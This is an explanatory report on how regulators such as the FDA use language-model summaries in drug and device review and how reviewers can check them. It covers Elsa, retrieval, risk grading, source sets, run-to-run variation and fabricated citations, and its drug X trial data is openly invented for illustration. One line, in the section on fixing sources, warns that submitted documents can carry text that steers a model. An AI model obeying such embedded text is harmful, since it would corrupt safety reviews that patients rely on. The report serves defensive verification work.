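# Verifying AI-Written Summaries of Scientific Evidence in Regulatory Review

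## What a regulatory review is and where AI summaries enter it

A regulatory review is the assessment that a government agency makes before a company may sell a medicine or a medical device. The agency checks whether the product works, whether its benefits outweigh its harms, and whether the company can make it to a consistent quality. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency does it in Britain. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the national agencies share the work on medicines.

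Reviews involve a lot of reading, and several agencies now give their staff large language models (LLMs) to help with it. An LLM is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes by predicting what comes next. It can summarize a trial, a set of published studies or a group of injury reports in seconds, but the summary may cite a study that does not exist, leave out a harm or make a benefit look larger than it was. To check a summary, a reader has to know where in the review it is used and what sources it is based on.

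### From submission to decision

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA a new drug application. The documents and data in it make up the submission. Most large agencies accept the same layout, the Common Technical Document, which has five modules ranging from administrative forms to the full reports of trials in patients. Each trial has a clinical study report that covers its plan, conduct and results. With tables and listings (line-by-line records of individual patients), a report can run to thousands of pages. Another module contains the company's own clinical summary, which may take several hundred pages, and a clinical overview of about thirty pages in which the company argues its case. The company has therefore condensed the evidence twice before the agency receives it.

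The FDA also receives the patient-level data, electronic tables with a row for each measurement or event in each patient. With these, an FDA statistician can rerun the company's main analysis, try other assumptions about the patients who dropped out, and recount the adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence in a patient during treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it. European assessors have mostly worked from the company's analyses, and EMA began a pilot with raw trial data only in 2022.

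A reviewer is the agency scientist who assesses a submission and is responsible for the written review. A new drug usually has a team of reviewers, including at least a physician, a statistician, a toxicologist and a chemist. The team has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA then aims to finish within ten months, or six if the drug has priority. During that time the reviewers question the company, read the published literature, look up how the agency treated similar drugs, and sometimes consult a panel of outside experts. A senior official relies on their written analysis to decide whether to approve the drug. An approved drug has a label, the prescribing information doctors use to learn whom to treat, at what dose and with what risks. The company drafts the label and the agency edits it. Agency staff continue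 to read adverse event reports after approval.

Device reviews follow a similar course but use different files. In *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review*, Athni (2026) gives the example of a reviewer assessing a new surgical implant, who may need to combine earlier submissions, clearances of related devices, the pivotal trial, and injury reports from a separate database.

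An LLM can now summarize material at nearly all of these steps. It can condense a study report, the company's overview or published papers, group adverse event reports, and compare a draft label with the labels of similar drugs. It can also draft parts of the written review. Patient-level data are a partial exception because they are numbers in tables, though the FDA's current tool also analyses data and draws charts. *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that FDA officials said in May 2026 that AI was not making regulatory decisions, but would not rule it out for the future.

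The agency wants to use AI summaries to save staff time. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, the lawyer Turow (2026) relays an estimate from officials at the same conference that staff used to spend about half their time gathering what they needed from guidance documents, regulatory history and submissions.

Companies also use, or are exploring, generative AI to draft submissions and technical documents and to answer regulators' questions, according to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026). Turow reports that drug and device makers are also building tools to analyse a submission before they file it, and FDA officials told them to expect the agency to apply AI to whatever they send. Hogan Lovells advises clients to check how "AI-ready" their summaries and key tables are.

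A company's LLM may draft the clinical overview from the study report, and the agency's LLM may then summarize that overview for the reviewer. If the first model left out a harm, the second cannot recover it from the overview. Agreement between the two texts is weak evidence that they report the study correctly, because the summary is based on the overview. A reviewer who wants independent confirmation has to check the tables and listings in the study report or the patient-level data.

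### How a language model produces a summary

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and starts again. Let *w*₁ to *w*ₙ be the tokens of a summary and *c* everything the model has in front of it, instructions and documents included. The probability of the whole summary is then

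P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ₋₁).

Developers first adjust the model's weights so that it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in a huge body of text. They then train it further to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. The formula has no term for truth. A true figure gets into the summary through *c* or through what the model's weights retain from training.

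If a reviewer asks a language model about the main trial of a heart drug without supplying a document, the model is likely to complete "admissions fell by" with a number common in texts about similar drugs. If the trial is famous, the number may well be right. If it is unpublished, as much of a submission is, the number can only be a guess, and the reviewer can't tell that from the text. The FDA's tool, Elsa, showed a mild form of this problem at its launch. Its built-in knowledge ended in April 2024, and two senior officials told the reporter Al-Faruque (*FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*, 2025) that it still named a former head of the agency as the current one. Staff have also reported that Elsa invented studies.

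When the model is given the study report, the true figure is part of *c*, and the tokens that copy it become by far the most probable. An FDA reviewer told Al-Faruque that they had uploaded test reports to Elsa, asked it questions about them and checked the answers, finding only two minor mistakes. This is one person's experience, but it is consistent with the mechanism, and the reviewer explained it in much the same way.

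Supplying the document makes an accurate summary more likely but does not guarantee one. The model can still copy from the wrong row, attach a number to the wrong group of patients, or turn a hedged sentence into a firm one, because these errors also produce probable sentences. Models can also take in only a limited amount of text at once. The document assistant in REGULUS, a tool at the Swedish medicines agency, accepts at most 100,000 tokens, or about 75,000 words, according to *AI@MPA toolbox*, an undated set of slides by Doyle, a data scientist at the agency. Many commercial models now accept several times as much, but a full submission can run to hundreds of thousands of pages and still does not fit.

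The usual method for large collections of documents is retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the documents into chunks, often a few hundred words long, and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meaning have vectors close together. It also turns the reviewer's question into a vector and measures how close it is to each chunk's vector, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them. The software then gives the model the question and the closest chunks, and the model writes from those chunks. Elsa uses this method, according to *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* (Chew and Yang, 2026), a column for companies that run trials. FDA officials described the same technique in May 2026, together with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to databases. According to Turow, they stressed that the combination lets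 staff trace an output to its source.

Traceability helps because it gives the reviewer something to check the summary against, but retrieval also adds a new way to fail. A chunk that ranks too low never reaches the model. If the question was about benefit, retrieval may miss a table of liver injuries in an appendix, and nothing in the finished summary will show the omission. Doyle rates the Swedish retrieval assistant as great for finding information in specific documents but "not good for horizontal comparisons", meaning questions that run across many documents. Summarizing the evidence from several trials requires such comparisons.

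When a person writes precisely and fluently about a trial, readers have some reason to think that the person has read the report, because it is hard to write that way without reading it. Readers can't infer this from an LLM's writing, because the same computation produces equally fluent prose whether a number came from the study report or was made up. According to Doyle's slides, LLMs are primarily trained to generate plausible text, "not to be truthful". Models have improved a good deal since the first tools of this kind, and later stages of training do reward correct answers, but the remaining errors are as fluently written as the text around them.

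Steven Musser, a senior scientist at the FDA, also warned at the May conference that an AI tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing the quality of the studies. That is probably too sweeping a claim about current models, which can compare study designs when prompted to. But if a reviewer asks only what the literature concludes, the model may just count the papers on each side. Turow, who reports Musser's remark, adds that outputs can vary between queries, so a second reviewer who repeats the question may get a different summary.

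### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA opened Elsa, a tool for reading, writing and summarizing, to all its employees on 2 June 2025. It listed summarizing adverse events and comparing labels among the tool's first uses. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, had set a 30 June deadline for this after a pilot with scientific reviewers. In a video that Al-Faruque quotes, he cited a reviewer who could now do two to three days of work in six minutes. It is unclear from the remark what the task was or whether the six minutes include any checking. Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* cites a report that some employees were uneasy, partly because the pilot had covered only the summarizing of texts. The tool's screen carried the notice "Elsa can make mistakes. Please verify responses."

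On 1 December 2025 the agency added agentic functions, meaning software that plans and carries out several steps in a row. The FDA listed pre-market reviews, the validation of reviews and post-market surveillance among the intended uses, and left it to staff whether to use them at all. (The same announcement dates Elsa's first deployment to May 2025, but the launch notice and later releases have June.)

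Version 4.0 of Elsa followed on 6 May 2026, together with HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a data platform that combines more than 40 separate sources of applications and submissions. The FDA listed document generation, data analysis, web search and the conversion of scanned pages into searchable text among the new features. The link to HALO is the bigger change for anyone checking a summary. Reviewers previously uploaded documents into each chat, so they knew which documents a summary was based on. "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data," said Jeremy Walsh, the agency's chief AI officer. The software now selects more of the documents, so a summary may draw on some that no reviewer chose. *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Sridhar Mantha, the acting chief information officer, told a conference that HALO keeps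 the data segmented by center, the FDA's name for its main divisions. The FDA also states that human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output, but its announcement does not explain how.

The published usage figures are high but hard to interpret. In December 2025 the FDA reported, based on internal data, that more than 70% of its staff were voluntarily using Elsa. In April 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told a House committee that more than 90% of FDA reviewers were using AI tools. The law firms Hogan Lovells and Sidley both repeat his figure, Sidley in *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months*. The two figures do not show a trend, because the first covers all staff and a single tool while the second covers reviewers and any AI tool. Neither measures how many reviews included a conclusion that relied on a generated summary, which is the figure needed here.

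The FDA did not name the model inside Elsa in any of its three announcements, so it has to be inferred from other reports. An official told Al-Faruque in June 2025 that it was Claude, made by Anthropic. In early March 2026, according to NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*, staff had both Claude and Google's Gemini in Elsa. President Trump had just ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute between the company and the Pentagon, and a banner on an internal FDA site announced that Gemini would become the primary model. A federal court paused the order on 26 March. The GSA, which buys technology for the rest of the government, then restored Anthropic's models to its own purchasing channels, but that did not by itself put Claude back into Elsa. Athni, writing at the end of May, treats the switch to Gemini as complete. Elsa most likely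 used Claude at launch, both models by early 2026, and mainly Gemini from that spring.

The switch matters for verifying summaries because an accuracy test on one model shows little about its successor. Chew and Yang argue that the whole chain of retrieval and prompts, which its builders had tuned to Claude, needed to be validated again, and that a review under way during the switch could contain inconsistent analyses from the two models.

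Accounts also conflict about which cloud service hosted Elsa. Axios reported that Elsa ran on Amazon's GovCloud at launch, and the FDA still wrote "GovCloud" in December 2025 but named Google Cloud in May 2026. Athni writes that the first version already ran on Google Cloud, probably by assuming that the later host was also the original one. The rest of the evidence is consistent with a move between December and May.

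The people who had pushed Elsa hardest left soon after version 4.0 appeared. Makary had apparently left before the end of May, when Sidley referred to him as the commissioner "at the time". Walsh and Mantha had left by late July, according to *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official for AI policy, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now led and governed the agency-wide work. The agency partly resolved this on 8 September, when it named Jared Seehafer its first deputy commissioner for technology and artificial intelligence. *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (Reuters, 2026) reports his appointment and Trump's choice in August of the White House aide Heidi Overton to lead the FDA.

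Seehafer's title is now out of date in one respect, because Executive Order 14434, of September 2026, has federal agencies write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" for the same technology. The change covers the FDA's letters, websites, reports and policy documents, according to RAPS's *FDA to refer to AI as 'super intelligence' going forward*, a notice from a society of regulatory professionals. The FDA explained on a page posted on 16 November that both terms may appear during the transition (FDA, 2026), so a search for only one may miss relevant documents.

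### Tools at the European agencies

EMA's best-known tool does less than Elsa. Scientific Explorer, available to EU regulators since March 2024, is a search engine for regulatory precedents that uses AI to extract key information from documents. Users can open all the source documents behind a result, according to EMA's user guide. The tool first covered past scientific advice to companies, and EMA later added applications to market new medicines. EMA's annual report dates that addition to 2025, while its *Artificial intelligence* web page gives March 2026, which may be the date of general release.

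REGULUS is more of a summarizing tool. It belongs to the Swedish Medical Products Agency, although Turow credits it to EMA. The agency runs it in-house on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Staff can upload one document for a summary or two for a comparison, or put questions to a database of European and American rules. The agency shares the wider toolbox around it, which Doyle says 24 agencies in the European network use. He advises them to treat the output like a junior colleague's work and to choose tasks for which "90% right" is a good start.

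In 2025 the European agencies collected 61 possible uses of AI, and drafting and summarizing formed one of the main groups. EMA plans to support the uses it prioritizes with a shared collection of validated prompts, so that assessors in different countries word the same question the same way.

### An invented application

The usefulness of a summary that is "90% right" depends on what the other 10% contains. Suppose a company applies to sell drug X, a tablet for people with heart failure. The drug and all its numbers are invented. In the main trial, investigators randomly assign half of 4,000 patients to the drug and half to placebo, then follow them for a year. They count the patients who go into hospital at least once and those who suffer a serious liver injury.

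| Outcome | Drug X (2,000 patients) | Placebo (2,000 patients) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 160 (8%) | 200 (10%) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.98) | 2 percentage points fewer |
| Serious liver injury | 12 (0.6%) | 3 (0.15%) | 4.0 (about 1.1 to 14) | 0.45 percentage points more |

The risk in each group is the number of patients with the event divided by the size of the group. Dividing the risk on the drug by the risk on placebo gives the risk ratio. Here that is 8% divided by 10%, or 0.80, which a company may fairly call a 20% relative reduction. Subtracting one risk from the other gives an absolute difference of 2 percentage points. One divided by 0.02 is 50, so doctors have to treat 50 people for a year to keep one out of hospital. Most readers will find "20% fewer admissions" more impressive than "one admission avoided for every 50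 people treated", although both describe the same result.

The 95% interval shows how far chance could have moved the result. Statisticians compute it on the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is −0.223 for a ratio of 0.80. The standard error here is the square root of 1/160 − 1/2,000 + 1/200 − 1/2,000, or about 0.101. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side and converting back gives 0.66 to 0.98. If investigators repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true ratio. The upper end is close to 1, which would mean no effect. In absolute terms, the data fit a reduction in admissions of anywhere from 3.8 to 0.2 percentage points, or from about 27 to about 440 people treated for each one who benefits.

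Liver injuries are rarer, and their interval is wide because there were only 15 events, but the estimated risk is still fourfold. For every 2,000 people who take drug X for a year, about 40 fewer go into hospital and 9 more have a serious liver injury. To judge whether the benefit outweighs the harm, the reviewer will check the study report for how many of the injuries were fatal, how many patients recovered and whether blood tests could have given warning.

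Suppose that an LLM summarizes the submission for the reviewer, and that the summary contains 400 claims. A claim is the smallest statement in a summary that a reader can check against a source. The sentence "In adults with heart failure, drug X reduced hospital admissions by 20% over one year" contains separate claims about the patients, the outcome measured, the size of the effect and the time period. If 90% of the claims are right, 40 are wrong. FDA officials reported 98% accuracy for AI-assisted redaction of documents, a different and probably easier task. At that rate, eight claims would still be wrong. Seven of them might concern trial sites and dates, while the eighth might give the upper end of the interval as 0.89 instead of 0.98, which would make a borderline result look secure. A count of wrong claims also misses omissions, since all 400 claims could be correct even if the summary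 never mentioned the 12 liver injuries.

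## Before the summary is written: setting the stakes, the sources and the questions

Checking all 400 claims in the summary against the study report would use up much of the time the reviewer of drug X had saved, but if the reviewer checked none of them, the agency might approve the drug without knowing about the liver injuries. How much checking is worthwhile depends mainly on what the reviewer will use the summary for, so it makes sense to decide that first. The reviewer also has to choose the sources and word the instructions before generating the summary, and those choices largely determine how long each check will take.

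### The FDA's credibility framework

The FDA has proposed a method for grading the risk of relying on an AI model. It appears in draft guidance for drug companies, the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). By credibility the agency means trust in a model's performance in one particular use, backed by evidence. The company works through seven steps:

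1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the model's output is credible in that context.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the use.

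Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is the severity and probability of a bad outcome if the answer is wrong. The company rates the two independently, so a small role for the model does not lower the rating for decision consequence. The FDA adapted the idea from an engineering standard for physics-based simulations of medical devices.

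The agency illustrates the rating with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. The model's influence is high because nothing else informs that choice. The consequence is also high because a participant sent home might have the reaction there, so the overall risk is high. Drug B is an injection sold in vials, and an AI camera system checks how full each vial is. The consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to dosing errors. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

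The FDA wants more evidence for higher-risk models. It may ask for very little about a low-risk model. A high-risk model has to meet stricter performance criteria, and the FDA may ask for a full description of the model and its training data.

The guidance is still a draft, and even a final version would only be a recommendation. In *DIA*, a report from the Drug Information Association's June meeting, Eglovitch (2026) quotes an FDA official saying that the agency was working through more than 1,400 comments. The agency's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still labeled the document a draft in mid-2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

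### Does it fit an agency's own summaries?

The FDA wrote the framework for companies, not for its own reviewers. The framework also exempts AI that companies use for operational efficiency, such as in internal workflows or drafting a submission, as long as this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. By the FDA's own reasoning, a reviewer's summary should not be exempt if it could make patients less safe, even though it resembles an internal workflow. This could happen if the summary omits the liver injuries and drug X reaches the market without a warning.

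The first three steps apply well here because they concern only the question, the other evidence and the stakes. The plan in step 4 is a poor fit. The FDA expects it to cover the model's architecture, training data and parameters, which a reviewer using a commercial LLM can't describe. The plan also depends on the model having one fixed job that its developers can test in advance, but reviewers ask an LLM for something slightly different each time. The FDA has an automated framework called REN Bench, which, according to Turow, validates LLM outputs against the agency's own datasets. Tests of this kind can estimate how often a model makes mistakes, but not whether a particular summary contains one.

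But a summary is easier to check than the prediction for drug A. Nobody can look up in advance whether a participant will have the reaction, so the company has to establish trust in the model. The reviewer of drug X can open the study report and see whether it lists 12 liver injuries, so much of the evidence for a summary's credibility can come from checking the summary itself.

Model influence is harder to rate. Drug B's manufacturer measures its sample of vials whatever the camera shows, but a reviewer who intends to read the safety tables may, close to a deadline, read only the summary. The model's influence is then high, even if the reviewer rated it low at the start. A low rating should depend on independent work the reviewer has already done, such as a count of adverse events from the patient-level data.

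### Grading three common uses

The ratings below apply the FDA's two factors to an agency's own work. They are not the FDA's ratings.

| Use | Model influence | Decision consequence | Risk | Minimum check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | Low, if the reviewer then reads it | Usually low | Low | Open the document |
| Summarizing background literature | Medium | Medium | Medium | Every citation, and every claim that the written review repeats |
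| Summarizing the main trial's safety results | High, unless the reviewer also analyses the data | High | High, or medium with a separate analysis | Every claim, plus a search for omitted harms |

If the reviewer asks for earlier FDA reviews of heart drugs that damaged the liver, a wrong result wastes a minute or so. A missing one matters more if the reviewer then writes that there is no precedent, and in that case a second search by ordinary keywords is worthwhile. LLMs seem fairly consistent at this kind of sorting. In *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials*, researchers had three models select studies for five reviews, three times each. Two open models made identical selections every time, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash the number of papers left to screen varied by at most four.

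The reviewer might want a one-page summary of the background literature on how well existing heart failure drugs work. The team probably knows the field, and the decision rests mainly on the company's trial, but an exaggerated figure for an older drug could still make drug X look unnecessary. If published studies are part of the case for approval, this use is high-risk.

The safety summary is different because a single wrong or missing line can change the decision. A reviewer who has already counted the liver injuries in the patient-level data is in much the same position as drug B's manufacturer, and the risk falls to medium. It shouldn't be rated any lower, because a mistake would be just as serious.

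### Fixing the sources

The source set is the fixed list of documents a summary may use. Without one, a checker who notices that a harm is missing can't tell whether the model left it out or never had the document that reports it. For drug X, the list should include the full study report with its tables and listings, the trial protocol and its amendments, the trial's entry in a public registry, and any journal article with its supplements. Articles are short, so the detailed tables of harms are often in the supplement. The registry entry lists the outcomes the investigators planned to measure and, for many trials, includes a table of serious adverse events.

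The list should give the version and date of each file, because companies amend reports and registry entries change. Now that Elsa can draw on HALO, the reviewer also has to limit the request to the listed documents or, if the tool does not allow that, save a list of what Elsa retrieved. Submitted documents can contain text that steers a model, so the reviewer should treat them as material to summarize and never as instructions.

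Elsa's web search may turn up a safety study published last week, which a closed set would miss, but the results of such searches are hard to repeat. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found low consistency between users of the AI tools. When searchers asked for additional articles, the tools also kept returning the same ones, which could convince someone too early that there was nothing more to find. In SourceCheckup, an earlier audit cited in *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), web sources failed to fully support at least half of the models' answers to medical questions.

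Reviewers can get most of the benefit of both an open search and a closed source set by separating the search from the summary. They look for candidate sources on the web and through a recorded database search, read what they find, and add the full text of the relevant ones to the source set. Then they close the set and have the model write from it alone.

### Writing down the outcomes and harms

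The reviewer should list what the summary has to report before seeing any draft. Someone who has just read a fluent summary will tend to check only what it includes, whereas a list makes a missing harm visible as an empty row. For drug X, the list would include hospital admissions, deaths, serious liver injuries, abnormal liver tests and patients who stopped treatment because of an adverse event. The reviewer can find other items in the protocol, the labels of similar drugs and the animal studies. For each item, the reviewer should ask for the number of patients with the event, the size of each group and the period covered, and should tell the model to write "not reported" if the sources don't give an answer. The reviewer should also ask for any other serious harms, in case the list missed some.

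Vaguely worded questions can get answers that are wrong or beside the point. Simmons, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Bespoke Large Language Model Pipeline*, tested a system that the UK Health Security Agency had built on Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model. When they asked how long a study had lasted, it sometimes gave the dates on which the journal had received or accepted the manuscript. When they asked which outcomes a study had monitored, it sometimes added ideas for future research from the discussion section. When they asked it to describe any relevant subgroups, it occasionally inferred some that the study did not describe. The model is old and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes, but reviewers can catch them with little effort by first trying the questions on a trial whose results they already know. According to Turow, FDA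 officials also regard validating prompts as part of quality assurance, and admit that nobody yet has a settled idea of what a good prompt is.

### Asking for a pointer with every claim

The instructions should require a document, page and table for every claim, preferably with the exact words or figures. If the claim that 12 of 2,000 patients had a serious liver injury comes with a table number, the reviewer can confirm it in under a minute, rather than possibly having to search a report of several thousand pages. Simple software can also check whether exact quotes appear in the source.

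A genuine quote may still fail to support the claim it is attached to. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models 222 questions about four clinical guidelines, on subjects such as blood pressure and diabetes, and told them to attach an exact quote to each claim. Eleven of the models attached exact quotes to at least 90% of their claims. For those eleven, the quotes fully supported between 33% and 78% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 attached genuine quotes to 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37% of its claims.

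Most of the other quotes supported part of the claim. For drug X, a model might write that the drug reduced admissions by 20% in adults with heart failure over one year, but quote only the risk ratio of 0.80. That quote supports the size of the effect but not the population or the period. Much of the missing support was in the guidelines, because the supported share rose to 85% when the researchers looked for better quotes in the sections Claude Opus 5 had read. An LLM judge, which the team had validated against human ratings, decided what counted as support. Asking for a pointer for each claim instead of each sentence should help, and it makes the gaps easier to see.

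### Recording the setup and repeating the request

The reviewer should save the exact instructions, the source list, the model's version and settings, the date, and the service used to send the request. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* recommends similar logging for regulated work and also recommends locking the model version. If a colleague later gets a different summary, these records help show whether someone changed the instructions or the model, or whether the output varied without any such change.

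A language model can change its verdict when it receives the same request again. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) tested seven models through two commercial services each, for a total of 14 deployments. Each of the 70 requests contained public FDA documents on a blood glucose meter and one requirement, and the model had to decide whether the documents satisfied it. Suzuki sent every request to each deployment five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 deployments changed their verdict on at least one request, and the least stable changed its verdict on 18 of the 70 within a single day.

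One requirement was that a study include at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level for each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, "Not satisfied" in another and "Cannot determine" in the other three. The two definite answers were based on different studies in the same document. Across all 70 requests, this model changed its verdict on 11 and its cited passages on 23, so it may repeat a verdict while citing different passages.

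The model's name alone did not identify what Suzuki had tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its cited passages on 11 requests through Anthropic's service and on one request through Amazon's. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts all day, then changed its verdict on one or two requests the next day, under the same version name. Suzuki measured only consistency, so his results don't show which answers were right.

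Part of the variation comes from the random choice of tokens. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which should produce the same text every time. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) gives three reasons why it may not. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, the cloud service may send the request to different hardware, and one changed token early on can alter everything that follows. Many services do not offer the setting, and eight of Suzuki's 14 deployments rejected it. He got 700 identical outputs, two days running, from an open-weight model on his own server, using software that keeps other users' requests from affecting the arithmetic. An agency that hosts its own models, as the Swedish one does, could try the same.

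When a model repeats an extraction, figures for outcomes seem to vary more than descriptions of the study. Simmons and colleagues ran each extraction ten times with the temperature close to zero. On average, 9.4 of the ten answers were identical for the study design but only 5.5 for the outcomes, although some of the differences were only in wording. *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction* reports the same pattern in three other older models, and suggests that outcome figures are harder to extract because they are in tables with several time points and subgroups. Elsa's data analysis may need repeating too. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) ran 48 combinations of model, prompt and temperature ten times each on one analysis task, and even at temperature zero some estimates led to different conclusions.

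Comparing runs is an easy way to find unstable claims. Suppose that a model gives a wrong number of liver injuries in 20% of runs, that the runs are independent, and that the reviewer's summary contains the error. Two further runs will both repeat it with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the comparison will expose it 96% of the time. If the model makes the mistake in 90% of runs, perhaps because a table is confusing, both extra runs will repeat it 81% of the time, so the comparison will usually miss it. The same arithmetic applies to omissions.

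Agreement between runs is therefore a poor substitute for checking the source. *MedNuggetizer* (2025) presents a tool that repeatedly extracts findings from medical documents, groups them and derives a confidence level for each. That can help a reviewer decide what to check first, but a finding that recurs in every run may still be wrong. Taking the most common rating from five runs did little to improve performance in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, where GPT-5-mini rated how far flaws in a study's methods might have distorted its results. All five runs agreed in 62% of cases.

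One run is enough to find a document. For the safety results of a main trial, three runs in separate sessions seem a reasonable minimum. If the runs differ on a number or a harm, the reviewer should check the table in the study report.

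## Checking that cited studies exist and support the claim

The reviewer can start with the references, which are quicker to check than most of the text. A reference can fail in four ways. The cited work may not exist (a fabricated citation). It may exist, but with a different title, journal or list of authors. It may be described correctly but not support the claim it is cited for (an unsupported citation). Finally, the journal may have retracted it (withdrawn it because of error or misconduct), or newer work may have replaced it.

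A recent lawsuit provides examples of the first three. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, invited applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. It cited seven articles across two notices, one of them *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026). In a declaration attached to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the organizations that sued, described how a legal assistant tried to find all seven.

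| Reference in the notices | What the legal assistant found |
|---|---|
| Hall and others, 2012 | No such article in the journal issue or on Hall's CV |
| Klaus, 2004 | Nothing in the publisher's online library, and no similar title on PubMed |
| Polis and Zabin, 2012 | Not in the issue; a similar title by the same authors in another journal |
| Manhart and others, 2011 | Not in the issue; a similar title by Manhart in another journal, about adults |
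| Sinai and others, 2012 | Not in the issue; a similar title in another journal |
| O'Donnell, 2009 | Exact match |
| Hebert-Beirne and others, 2017 | Exact match |

### Four checks, cheapest first

The reviewer begins by looking up an identifier. Most journal articles have a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that the publisher registers. Medical articles usually also have a number in PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical literature. The reviewer enters the code and checks whether it leads to an article, which should take well under a minute. Simple software can do this for a whole reference list. HHS gave no identifier for any of its seven references, so the legal assistant had to paste authors, titles and journals into Google. Telling the model to give an identifier for every reference can avoid this. A missing code is only weak evidence that a study doesn't exist,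 because many older reports and agency documents never had one.

This step is even easier if the reviewer has limited the summary to a fixed list of sources, because any reference not on the list fails. Study reports in a submission have no DOI, but the reviewer can identify them by document number and version instead.

Next, the reviewer compares the title, authors, journal, year and pages with the publisher's record. A model can attach a working DOI to the wrong article, and only this comparison will reveal the mismatch. HHS placed the Hall article on pages 1 to 8 of the March 2012 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*. The legal assistant checked the issue's table of contents and found nothing by Hall or with that title. The print articles in that issue began at page 388, so none could have been on pages 1 to 8.

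It takes longer to show that a work does not exist than to find one that does. For the five references that failed, the legal assistant went through journal issues or a publisher's library and then searched the authors' publication lists. Talmor dates the search to 4 July 2026, so all five apparently took no more than a day. The evidence that a work does not exist is stronger for some references than for others. It is very strong for the Hall article, because a journal's table of contents is complete. The supposed publisher of the Klaus report is an anti-abortion group whose online library may not hold everything it issued in 2004, and PubMed would not normally list such a report. The Klaus report was probably invented, but that is less certain.

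The reviewer should look for the work itself rather than texts that mention it. Google Scholar creates some entries from reference lists, so an invented article can appear there once someone has cited it. The HHS notices are also online now, and a model with web search may find the Klaus report in them, along with a description of its results.

The Manhart reference is hard to classify. HHS cited an article on "sex partner concurrency" among adolescents, in a 2011 issue of the *American Journal of Public Health*. Lisa Manhart wrote an article whose title begins with the same words, but it covers urban residents aged 18 to 39 and appeared in *Sexually Transmitted Diseases*. Talmor counts this as a real article with the wrong details. A stricter checker could call it fabricated, because no article about adolescents with that title turned up. HHS fabricated two of its seven references by the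 lenient count and five by the strict one. Published fabrication rates depend on the same choice, so comparing two of them requires knowing how the researchers counted.

The third check is to read the passage cited for the claim. This takes the most time, from a minute for a well-marked table to much longer for a long article with no page reference. The reviewer compares the patients, treatment, outcome and direction of the result with those in the claim. HHS cited Manhart for the claim that adolescents who receive "body literacy" education make healthier decisions. Public Citizen (2026), whose lawyers represent three of the plaintiffs, pointed out that the real article concerns adults and infection rates. HHS also cited the Sinai review as evidence that girls who receive this education are more likely to remain abstinent. According to Public Citizen, the real review covers how well fertility-awareness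 methods prevent pregnancy.

Public Citizen does not explain why the third misdescribed article, by Polis and Zabin, would also fail to support HHS's statement that young people understand their fertility poorly. The article is about young adults who believe they are infertile, so it might give the statement some support. A reviewer who finds wrong details should therefore still read the real article before deleting the claim.

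Even when a citation exactly matches a real paper, the paper still needs to be read to check that it supports the claim. HHS cited a real article by O'Donnell for the statement that learning experiences and a supportive environment can change people's lifestyles. Its title and one-page length suggest that it defines health promotion. It can show how O'Donnell uses the term, but it can hardly show that health promotion works.

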